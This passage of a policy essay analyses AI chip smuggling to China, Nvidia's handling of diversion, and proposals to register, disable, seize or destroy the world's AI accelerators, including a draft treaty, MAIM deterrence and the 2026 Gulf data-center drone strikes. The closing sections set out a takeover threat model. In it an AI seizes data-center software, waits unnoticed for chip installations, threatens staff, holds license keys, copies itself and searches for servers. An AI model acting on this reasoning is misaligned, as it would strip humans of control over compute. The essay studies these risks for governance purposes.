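Customs records are a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, at the average price in the largest prosecution, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. Some of it may be ordinary servers or bookkeeping differences, but 180,000 H100e would be more than a quarter of the central estimate, from trade with Malaysia alone.

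### The prosecutions

The largest case involves servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the final user. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and that many more went there over the whole period.

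When the manufacturer sent auditors that August, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas and prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023. The Justice Department announced charges 29 months later, in March 2026, although BIS had suspected the buyer for some time and had put a hold on shipments to it. The department didn't report recovering any of the servers at the time. One of the three defendants, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026.

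Investigators did better in a smaller case in Houston. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that a businessman and others exported, or tried to export, between October 2024 and May 2025. He and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from the wider network. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case, worth perhaps $45 million, as having reached China, so investigators may have stopped much of the rest.

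That $50 million is the only large recovery in these cases. At roughly $25,000 a chip, everything smuggled in the two years would have cost around $12 billion, so less than half a percent of it by value was recovered.

New cases keep appearing. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California technology company owner accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, nearly twice the value in the Houston case.

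### What Nvidia knew

For years Nvidia denied that smugglers were getting its best chips into China, at one point saying there was "no evidence of chip diversion". After a second set of indictments in March 2026, it told CRN that its customer checks worked well, because those would-be smugglers had received no GPUs from Nvidia (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The checks may have stopped those people, but that doesn't show whether other smugglers went unnoticed.

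Jensen Huang stopped denying the smuggling when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public admission.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff visited its data centers and cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 could be in China, or some could be in transit or at sites Nvidia didn't visit. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. He said Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let inspectors look at some of the hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and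 prosecutors haven't charged it.

Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes Huang as saying that the earlier denials were "not a lie" because he had believed Megaspeed wasn't diverting chips. Nvidia earns more if it doesn't look too closely. But it had the sales records and access to the buildings, and a year and a half after Huang learned of the government's investigation, Nvidia still hadn't seen 50,000 of the chips one customer had bought. In his written statement to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang mentions new software for locating chips but concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone.

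### From one border to the whole world

A government that cared enough could surely do better than this. CNAS puts the BIS budget for export enforcement at about $55 million, enough to buy roughly 1,300 B300s. Smugglers probably made $140 million in profit in just three reported cases. American agents also have no authority inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise them openly. Chinese police could start with those advertisements if their government joined a search.

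The smugglers also left plenty of evidence. In the Houston case, more than $50 million arrived by wire transfer from China. Security cameras filmed two men preparing the replica servers. The mismatch in the Malaysian trade figures appeared in government statistics. A better-staffed agency, or an AI system that could read all the records at once, might have connected this evidence much sooner.

Timing also matters less to a search than to export enforcement. An export official who learns of a shipment a year late has already failed to keep the chips out of China. Someone trying to collect every chip can still use the information if they can get into the building where the chips ended up. Epoch AI makes the related point that catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier shipments.

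The smuggled chips should have been among the easiest in the world to track. Most were new, they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Nvidia or a server maker knew the first buyer. Few of those things are true of a six-year-old A100 that has changed hands twice. Smuggling is also easier to detect than an owner's failure to declare a server they already have, because it involves a seller, a buyer, a shipper and a payment, any of which can expose it.

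The smuggled chips are about 3 percent of the world's stock, but most of that stock was never likely to be smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that none of them came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. They would therefore have come from the 3.4 million H100e of Nvidia capacity that it assigns to everyone else. The 660,000 H100e smuggled is about a fifth of that, though the share could be as low as 9 percent or as high as 47. The share would vary by type of buyer, since the smuggling ran mostly through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. A worldwide search would depend on records to find these kinds of buyers.

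A worldwide ban might also make smuggling more profitable. Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, even though they could buy Huawei chips legally and rent Nvidia chips abroad. If every legal source disappeared, the remaining chips would presumably be worth much more to anyone willing to take the risk. Harsher penalties would discourage smuggling, and it's hard to guess which effect would be larger.

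If investigators and journalists detected only a quarter of the smuggling, they missed about 500,000 H100e, or 2.4 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's upper estimate for secret diversion under a well-enforced deal was lower, at 1.4 percent of the world's capacity. The two figures don't contradict each other, because a treaty with inspectors inside China should catch more than an understaffed export office. But the lower estimate depends on enforcement that no government has yet managed.

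Prosecutors, journalists and researchers have studied this smuggling for more than two years, and Epoch AI's estimate of how much was smuggled still ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The difference would be enough for thirteen rival AIs that needed 100,000 H100e each. Nobody has published an estimate for 2026, when smugglers had many more chips to choose from but also lost several of their largest known suppliers.

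## Seizing the chips or switching them off

Smugglers got chips past a government that had to rely on licenses and prosecutions, but within its own borders a government can send officials into the buildings that hold chips. About three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is probably in the United States, so Washington could reach more of it by law than any other government could. But the quarter outside the country would still be nearly 12 million H100e, based on the middle of the earlier estimate, which put sales at about 47 million by early December 2026.

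### What one government could order

The legally safest way for the US government to seize the chips is to pay for them. The Fifth Amendment lets it take private property for public use if it compensates the owner, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests using this power to bring AI chips under supervision. At the price of new B300s, about $17,000 per H100e, the 35 million H100e on American soil would cost about $600 billion. Older chips are worth less, but owners would also want money for their servers and lost business.

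Emergency powers would be faster but much easier to challenge. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders for national defense ahead of a company's other orders. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. That dispute was about the Pentagon's access to Anthropic's technology, not about chips, but a similar order might make a cloud company rent its capacity to the government. Everyone else would then lose the use of those chips, even though none had been moved.

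The Act probably doesn't authorize outright seizure. Business Today (2026) notes that it doesn't typically let the government seize companies, and that companies can challenge its use in court. LawAI, a legal research group, says courts are skeptical when agencies claim vast authority under ambiguous laws, and that the Supreme Court used this reasoning to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. In 1952, the Court also blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. A new law from Congress would remove most of these doubts, but the government would still have to pay the owners.

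Even requiring companies to report their computing clusters caused a dispute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required cloud companies to report those above 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that important parts of the order stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order showed that such reporting is practical, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies had a reason to lie.

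The American government could also order American companies to shut down the chips they own abroad. If a tenth of American-owned capacity is in other countries, which is only a guess, this would raise the share of the stock the government could reach from 75 percent to about 83 percent. About 8 million H100e would still be out of reach, and a host country could forbid the companies to obey. China's government might meet less resistance at home, but Chinese companies probably own no more than 13 percent of the stock.

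### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted the most detailed plan for reaching the rest, an international agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. The agreement would start with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition and press other countries to join. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval for smaller runs above 10^22. Owners could keep using their chips to run existing AI models.

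Each country would first make owners declare every "covered chip cluster", meaning any group of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place or linked by a fast enough connection. The definition doesn't require the chips to be running, so it seems to include those in warehouses. Broken chips also count until officials certify that they have been destroyed.

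Within 120 days, each country would give a new international body a register of these clusters. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

The clusters would also have to be at monitored sites by the 120-day deadline. Data centers above 10,000 H100e could usually stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move them to a larger site, but would still own them and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and only this one requires owners to consolidate their chips. They think consolidation makes enforcement more reliable, because an operator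 can cut the power to a whole site from one point.

Inspectors would then watch the sites continuously, using cameras and power readings, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. A country could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, with access within 24 hours. Every member of the executive council would have to agree to the inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection on its own territory, although a veto would look very suspicious.

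Finally, the strict factory-to-site tracking described earlier would cover new chips. Factories that officials couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could limit total production. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no chips or chipmaking equipment.

An appendix sets out a more gradual schedule for registering the clusters:

| Cluster size (H100e) | Registered by |
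|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 |
| Above 100 | Day 100 |
| Above 16 | Year 2 |

This conflicts with the agreement's main text, which gives every covered cluster 120 days. Two years seems more realistic for the smallest clusters. The first day would matter most, because sites above 10,000 H100e probably hold 73 to 89 percent of running capacity, based on the site sizes assumed earlier. Registering those sites in a day would be possible only if governments had already located them, as the plan assumes.

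### Eight chips or sixteen

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100e mainly because of how long a forbidden training run would take:

time = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At half their peak speed, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do small training runs, but a banned one would take years. The limit also doesn't affect most private individuals, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

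Yudkowsky and Soares propose a limit of eight H100s. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on their book's website, they concede that this would hamper a few people with interesting projects, but argue that a limit set too high could kill everyone. Another page, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the limit twice as high, at 16 H100e, and describes it as probably still safe for some time. Under the draft treaty, a 15-member council would approve challenge inspections by majority vote, so no single country could veto one.

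A limit of 16 H100e rather than eight would let owners of H100s keep a second server. The choice matters less for newer hardware, because one eight-chip B300 server counts as about 20 H100e. A hospital that bought one this year would exceed either limit.

Scher and colleagues also limit memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit covers chips that are more capable than their H100e count suggests. Fourteen H20s with 96 gigabytes each would exceed it, although they do only about as much arithmetic as two H100s. Three of Apple's 512-gigabyte Mac Studios might exceed it too, if regulators counted them as AI hardware.

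Owners whose chips fell below the limits could keep them at home or in the office, as long as they didn't combine them into a larger cluster or use them for banned training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales above one H100e. They could also buy chips from small owners, offer cheap electricity to people who moved chips into monitored sites, and buy broken chips so nobody repaired them.

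Many chips would therefore remain unsupervised even if everyone complied. If 10,000 owners each kept one eight-chip H100 server, together they would legally hold 80,000 H100e. Scher and colleagues accept this, but they also want to restrict AI research, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability.

### Checking what owners declare

A register is useful only if other countries believe it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking what declared chips are doing from checking for undeclared ones, and describes six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

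The idea is that each of the six methods could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat them all. The technical methods need much more research before they could withstand a determined state, while those that rely on people could start soon.

These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues chose that scope partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. The draft agreement extends supervision to clusters hundreds of times smaller, which may have only one or two employees to interview.

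Researchers have made some progress on monitoring declared data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint and the time of all data that enters or leaves a data center, so that the owner could later show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. This wouldn't cover a data center that inspectors don't know about. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors would very likely know about the large clusters under an agreement, but a cheat might have a small secret one.

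### Switching chips off

A government might not need to take the chips if it could stop people from using them. Cloud companies already do this when they suspend a customer's account. A suspension takes effect almost immediately, but the cloud company still has working chips, and the customer may find another provider. Companies that own their servers don't depend on a cloud account.

A manufacturer can also refuse to supply updates, repairs and spare parts, but based on the earlier failure figures, the existing chips could take decades to wear out. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with important security fixes, so that owners could refuse the tracking only by going without the fixes.

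The more ambitious proposals put the control inside the chip. Ansari describes one design in which thousands of security circuits each guard a piece of the chip's essential logic. Each circuit has a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and only a new digital license can refill it. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand of these circuits would use about 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

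Another design would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal speed. Part of this idea has a commercial precedent, because Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also proposes that each chip connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters.

| Method | Status | Works on chips already sold? | Works on a chip with no connection? |
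|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company suspends an account | In use | Yes, if rented | No |
| Operator cuts the power to a site | Possible now | Yes | Yes, if the chip is at the site |
| Maker withholds updates and parts | Possible now | Yes, but very slowly | Yes, but very slowly |
| License inside the chip expires | Proposal | No | Yes, once its allowance runs out |
| Authority sends a command to disable the chip | Proposal | No | No |

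Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about retrofitting old chips and think it could take one or two years once the technology exists. But officials would need to find the chips first. A built-in license is therefore a way to control future chips, but it does little about the 47 million H100e already sold.

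### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025, says the company's GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and never should, because a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it.

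Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives a week earlier over suspected tracking features in the H20. The company published the post in English and Chinese.

The post's security argument is still good, although much of the post criticizes secret backdoors and the licensing proposals are public. Even a publicly known switch would be dangerous if someone stole the keys, and GPUs also run medical scanners and air-traffic systems.

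Some designs would split control among several governments, which only partly solves the problem. If every government had to approve each new license, any one of them could shut down all the chips by refusing. If a majority were enough, at least half the governments would have to refuse to cause a shutdown, but a government that considered something dangerous could not stop a majority from allowing it. Ansari thinks many states would reject any system that gave others this much power over their computers.

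### How many owners would have to comply

For a government that issues orders, the number of owners matters more than the number of sites, because one order to Microsoft covers dozens of buildings. The table divides the 47 million H100e among owners, using earlier estimates and several guesses. The assumptions are that the five hyperscalers have 65 percent of the stock, that Broadcom has delivered the TPUs Anthropic ordered, and that the smallest owners average 50 H100e each.

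| Owners | Number | Capacity (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 5 | 30.6 | 65% |
| SpaceX, CoreWeave and Anthropic | 3 | 4.7 | 10% |
| Chinese companies | 20 | 4.0 | 9% |
| Larger neoclouds | 80 | 4.8 | 10% |
| Smaller neoclouds, larger companies, public laboratories and the best-equipped universities | 625 | 1.8 | 4% |
| Other companies and universities | 22,000 | 1.1 | 2% |

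If the largest owners comply first, the first 28 account for 39.3 million H100e, or 84 percent of the total. Reaching 90 percent takes another 3 million H100e, held by about 50 neoclouds with an average of 60,000 each. The same method gives the number of owners needed for the other targets. The range allows for 10,000 to 50,000 owners in the last group, still with 50 H100e each.

| Share of capacity | Owners who must comply | Range | Capacity left out (H100e) |
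|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 80 | 70–100 | 4.7 million |
| 99% | about 13,000 | 1,500–41,000 | 470,000 |
| 99.9% | about 22,000 | 10,000–50,000 | 47,000 |

The first row is fairly reliable because it depends mostly on companies whose size analysts can estimate. The other two rows depend on how many ordinary companies have a server or two, which nobody has counted. Still, under almost any plausible estimate, a government would need the cooperation of thousands of small owners to reach 99.9 percent.

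Large owners could accidentally leave more chips off the register than small owners who ignore the order. If the five hyperscalers each lost track of 1 percent of their chips, about 306,000 H100e would be missing, compared with 110,000 H100e, scattered over some 2,200 places, if a tenth of the 22,000 smallest owners ignored the order. An inspector with limited time should probably spend much of it in hyperscalers' warehouses.

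### Refusal, cost and privacy

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is currently willing to sign their agreement. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, and that the United States and China together could persuade almost every other country to join. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while countries outside the agreement would struggle to buy any. If a country refused to join and worked toward superintelligence, the draft allows members to respond with sanctions and eventually force.

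The plan depends heavily on China. If Chinese companies kept their 4 million H100e, full compliance everywhere else would collect only 91.5 percent of the stock, and reaching 90 percent would require chips from about 8,700 owners instead of 80. A country could also join and later leave. The draft requires a year's notice and makes a departing country give up its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment, but North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

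Scher and colleagues reject supervising only new chips, because the old ones would become a smaller share of the total but hardly fewer in number. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding something.

People would lose less if the chips were supervised rather than destroyed, since they could go on using existing AI models. But a country that broke the agreement would still have its data centers and might build a superintelligence before others could react. If the world dismantled its chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues considered this and decided that the extra safety wasn't clearly worth the loss.

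Privacy is harder to protect when supervision extends to small owners. Inspectors could see medical records, trade secrets or military work, and a government could abuse its power over everyone's computers. Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more than supervision would. They also note that American nuclear plants already have two resident government inspectors each. But the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors only about 700 declared nuclear facilities, and inspecting even a few thousand server rooms would take a much larger workforce. Moving small clusters into shared sites would make inspection more practical, though their owners would have to trust whoever ran the building.

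### An AI that controls the software

An AI system that had taken over the software of the large data centers could refuse to run anyone else's work and use the chips itself, without getting a court order or moving the chips. If it controlled the hyperscalers' systems, it would have most of the world's running capacity.

It could do much less about chips with no network connection. By the earlier estimate, about 37 million of the 47 million H100e were running in early December 2026. No software command could reach the 10 million still waiting for installation. Some military and laboratory systems are also deliberately isolated from outside networks.

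Company records would show the AI where many of the stored chips were, but it would still need people or robots to collect or destroy them. If nobody had noticed the takeover, the AI might only have to wait for owners to install the chips in data centers it already controlled. Installation usually takes two or three months, so most of the 10 million H100e would be running by the spring.

Once people noticed, they could stop installing chips and disconnect some of those already running. Even if the AI controlled a site's electrical systems, staff inside the building could still unplug servers. To stop them, the AI would have to persuade, pay or threaten people, or use machines of its own.

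Built-in licenses would give such an AI a much easier option. If it held the keys, it could withhold new licenses, and every chip outside its control would stop working once its allowance ran out, even with no internet connection. A stored chip would keep its allowance until someone switched it on, but could then work only for a limited time.

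## Destroying the chips by force

A government can order owners within its borders to give up their chips, but a rival government can refuse, which leaves only force or the threat of it. The best-known proposal for using force would stop one AI project at a time. In the best-documented wartime attack on commercial data centers, drones disrupted a few buildings for weeks. Destroying all the world's AI chips would be a much larger task, and at the present rate of shipments, makers could replace them all in about a year.

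### Threatening a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicted that states would threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. The paper called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower every other state. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
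2. Its rivals would feel threatened in either case, so they would want to disable the project before it succeeded.
3. They would have ways to do this, from covert interference with training runs to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers.
4. Each state would foresee this and hold back from an outright bid for superintelligence.

The sabotage is meant to stop a project, and it could do that while leaving nearly every chip intact. It succeeds if a training run fails or a data center loses six months.

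Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to the paper's critics. They want states to start with milder forms of sabotage and to keep telling each other what would provoke a stronger response. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their own successors.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says something like this may arise even if no government adopts it as policy. But it would be stable only if each side could both see and sabotage the other's projects, and critics doubt that either condition holds.

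### Could it work?

Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker who wanted to destroy most of the world's chips would have to hit about that many, since three quarters of running capacity is probably in 225 to 580 sites. Threatening a single project would require far fewer targets. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced models depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centers, which give off too much heat to put underground easily. But the United States has several leading developers, so delaying only one might achieve little.

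Knowing when to attack is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than the MAIM paper acknowledges. Mazarr adds that no stage of that progress is an obvious time to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion would be one, and that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

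That comparison is imperfect because everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas a laboratory can hand its research over to AI one task at a time, and its staff might disagree about when the process was complete. There may also be little time to react. David Abecassis, who helped draft the international agreement described earlier, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months or years.

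Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked by a rival, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that kept going would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This reply is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence, but a weaker one if the goal is to prevent it.

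Mazarr worries most that both sides would be permanently ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja think the race itself creates this danger, because a frightened state would be tempted to attack with or without a written doctrine. They are probably right about the temptation, but that doesn't show that open threats would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that projects could become highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, which would be much more dangerous.

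The two camps therefore give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend parts of its own AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also recommend making the AI industry more resilient. If governments followed the RAND researchers' advice, the chips would be in more places and harder to find, so removing them all would be more difficult.

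### Drone strikes in the Gulf

In March 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones damaged three Amazon data centers. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit one of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, causing sparks and a fire. About 60 Amazon cloud services were down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

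Amazon soon said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to another in Bahrain had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The company's statement, reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, lists structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery were among the services that failed, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

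Amazon expected a prolonged recovery and asked customers to move their work to other regions. About three weeks later, drone activity disrupted its Bahrain operations again. This time Amazon did not confirm any direct damage to its buildings, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). Its status page still listed services as disrupted on March 24, but Amazon had last updated the page on March 3, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), so it is hard to tell how much Amazon had restored between the two incidents.

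Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. The effect on the world's stock of AI chips was probably negligible. Amazon's descriptions of the damage don't mention accelerators, and most of the reported failures were in ordinary online services. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud but didn't disclose whether the strikes had affected it.

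The strikes are better evidence about causing outages than about destroying hardware. A fire or power failure can close a building for weeks even if many of the machines inside still work or can be repaired. That might be enough for a state that only wanted to delay a rival, but anyone who wanted to destroy the chips would have to enter the building afterwards to check that they no longer worked and couldn't be repaired.

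We also can't infer much from the three damaged facilities about how many a determined state could hit, because there is no sign that Iran tried to destroy every data center within range.

### The loss and the replacement

Suppose an attacker had destroyed every chip at the 86 sites Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026. Those sites had 44 percent of running capacity, so about 18 million H100e would have been left running elsewhere. Another 5 or 6 million H100e had shipped but weren't running yet, so the attacker would have missed nearly two thirds of all the chips ever sold.

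The result is similar for the 99 sites in the database in early December. Destroying them would leave the world with about 20 million H100e running and 10 million waiting for installation. Twenty million is roughly what was running at the end of March 2026, so the attack would undo about eight months of growth. This estimate is rough because the sites' share of running capacity is so uncertain. The attack could leave anywhere from 21 to 70 percent of that capacity.

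How quickly makers could replace the loss depends on current shipments. If these have grown 2.5-fold from the 4.5 million H100e of late 2025, in line with Epoch AI's trend, they are now about 11.25 million a quarter, or 3.75 million a month. At a constant rate:

months to replace = capacity lost ÷ monthly shipments

If shipments keep growing at the same pace, replacement is faster:

years to replace = ln(1 + k × capacity lost ÷ yearly shipments) ÷ k

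Here k is the natural logarithm of 2.5, about 0.92, and yearly shipments start at 45 million H100e.

| Chips destroyed | Capacity lost (million H100e) | Share of stock left | Replacement at today's rate | Replacement if shipments keep growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest sites | 4.85 | 90% | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |
| All 99 tracked sites | 17 | 64% | 4.5 months | 3.9 months |
| Everything now running | 37 | 21% | 10 months | 7 months |
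| The whole stock | 47 | 0% | 12.5 months | 9 months |

Even the scenario in the last row, which nobody has a plausible plan to carry out, would destroy only about a year's production. The stock is so new that replacing it would mostly mean repeating the industry's recent output.

The new chips would need data centers to house them, though. Owners have recently been bringing about 3 million H100e a month into operation, so installing 17 million would take about six months at that pace. It would probably take longer, because much of the current construction is at sites the attacker is assumed to have destroyed.

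The industry could probably afford to rebuild. Epoch AI estimates that a new gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, rebuilding and re-equipping the 99 sites, which total 15.7 gigawatts, would cost almost $600 billion. That is a little over seven months of the industry's capital spending, which Epoch AI says is approaching $1 trillion a year. However, investors might hesitate to fund sites that could be attacked again.

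These calculations assume that the attacker destroys every chip at a site. If a fifth of the chips at the 99 sites still worked or could be repaired, their owners would recover 3.4 million H100e.

They also assume that the factories keep running, which is a big assumption in a war between major powers. Nearly all the chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply for months or years. A blockade would stop replacements but would not affect the chips already sold. If an attacker destroyed the 99 sites and ended production, 30 million H100e would remain. At the 9 percent annual failure rate used earlier, nearly 19 million would still work five years later.

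### States and coalitions

A hostile state would have the least reason to destroy every chip, because it would want to keep its own. Even if it somehow destroyed every accelerator in the United States, other countries would still have about 12 million H100e. It could do the damage quickly, but the United States could retaliate just as quickly, and an attack on that scale would probably mean nuclear war.

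Retaliation can also fall on third countries. Iran responded to American and Israeli strikes by attacking the UAE, where it hit an American company's buildings. Months before that war, Hendrycks and Khoja had compared MAIM to the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. Iran's attacks are an example of how an adversary might respond to such an effort.

A coalition that included both the United States and China would have far greater reach. It would rarely need force, because its members could give orders to chip owners in their own countries, and it would need force only against countries that refused. Removing the chips would be slow, since registering the smallest clusters might take two years, but the coalition could make the removal last by also controlling the chip factories. If China refused, the other members would have to choose between leaving about 4 million H100e with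 Chinese companies and attacking a nuclear power.

### Would it be easy for a superintelligence?

A superintelligence might not face these limits. People who disagree about this often disagree about how quickly intelligence turns into physical power. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop "superweapons" and could even undermine nuclear deterrence. If so, an AI acting for itself might be able to do the same. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. He argues that many of its advantages would take years to have practical effects, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. He also thinks some fields, including biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex and random for more intelligence to bring proportional gains.

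Mazarr is writing about competition between states, but gradual progress would also matter for the chip question. Several AI systems of similar ability might then exist at once, and none could seize or destroy the others' chips unopposed. Faster software progress would not fully answer his argument, because factories, vehicles and robots still take time to build.

However capable the AI is, it runs on accelerators, so it would need to capture the large sites in working order. People fighting back would target those same sites. Much of the AI's hardware would be in buildings whose locations are public, and it would depend on power plants that humans still ran. A desperate government might bomb its own country's data centers. The AI could reduce this risk by acting secretly or copying itself to many places, but it would then depend on the same scattered hardware that makes a complete search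 difficult.

No complete list of the chips exists. A superintelligence could surely learn more from sales records, electricity bills and private messages than human investigators can, and might identify most of the university and company servers within days. It would have to send people or machines to search for any server that had left no trace in any record.

The number of known places with accelerators might not be much of an obstacle. Companies and universities keep them in 8,000 to 60,000 places, according to the earlier estimates. If the AI commanded 10,000 teams and each could clear one place a day, they could finish in less than a week. Searching every building that might contain an unlisted server would take much longer, and destroying gaming cards as well would mean searching millions of homes.

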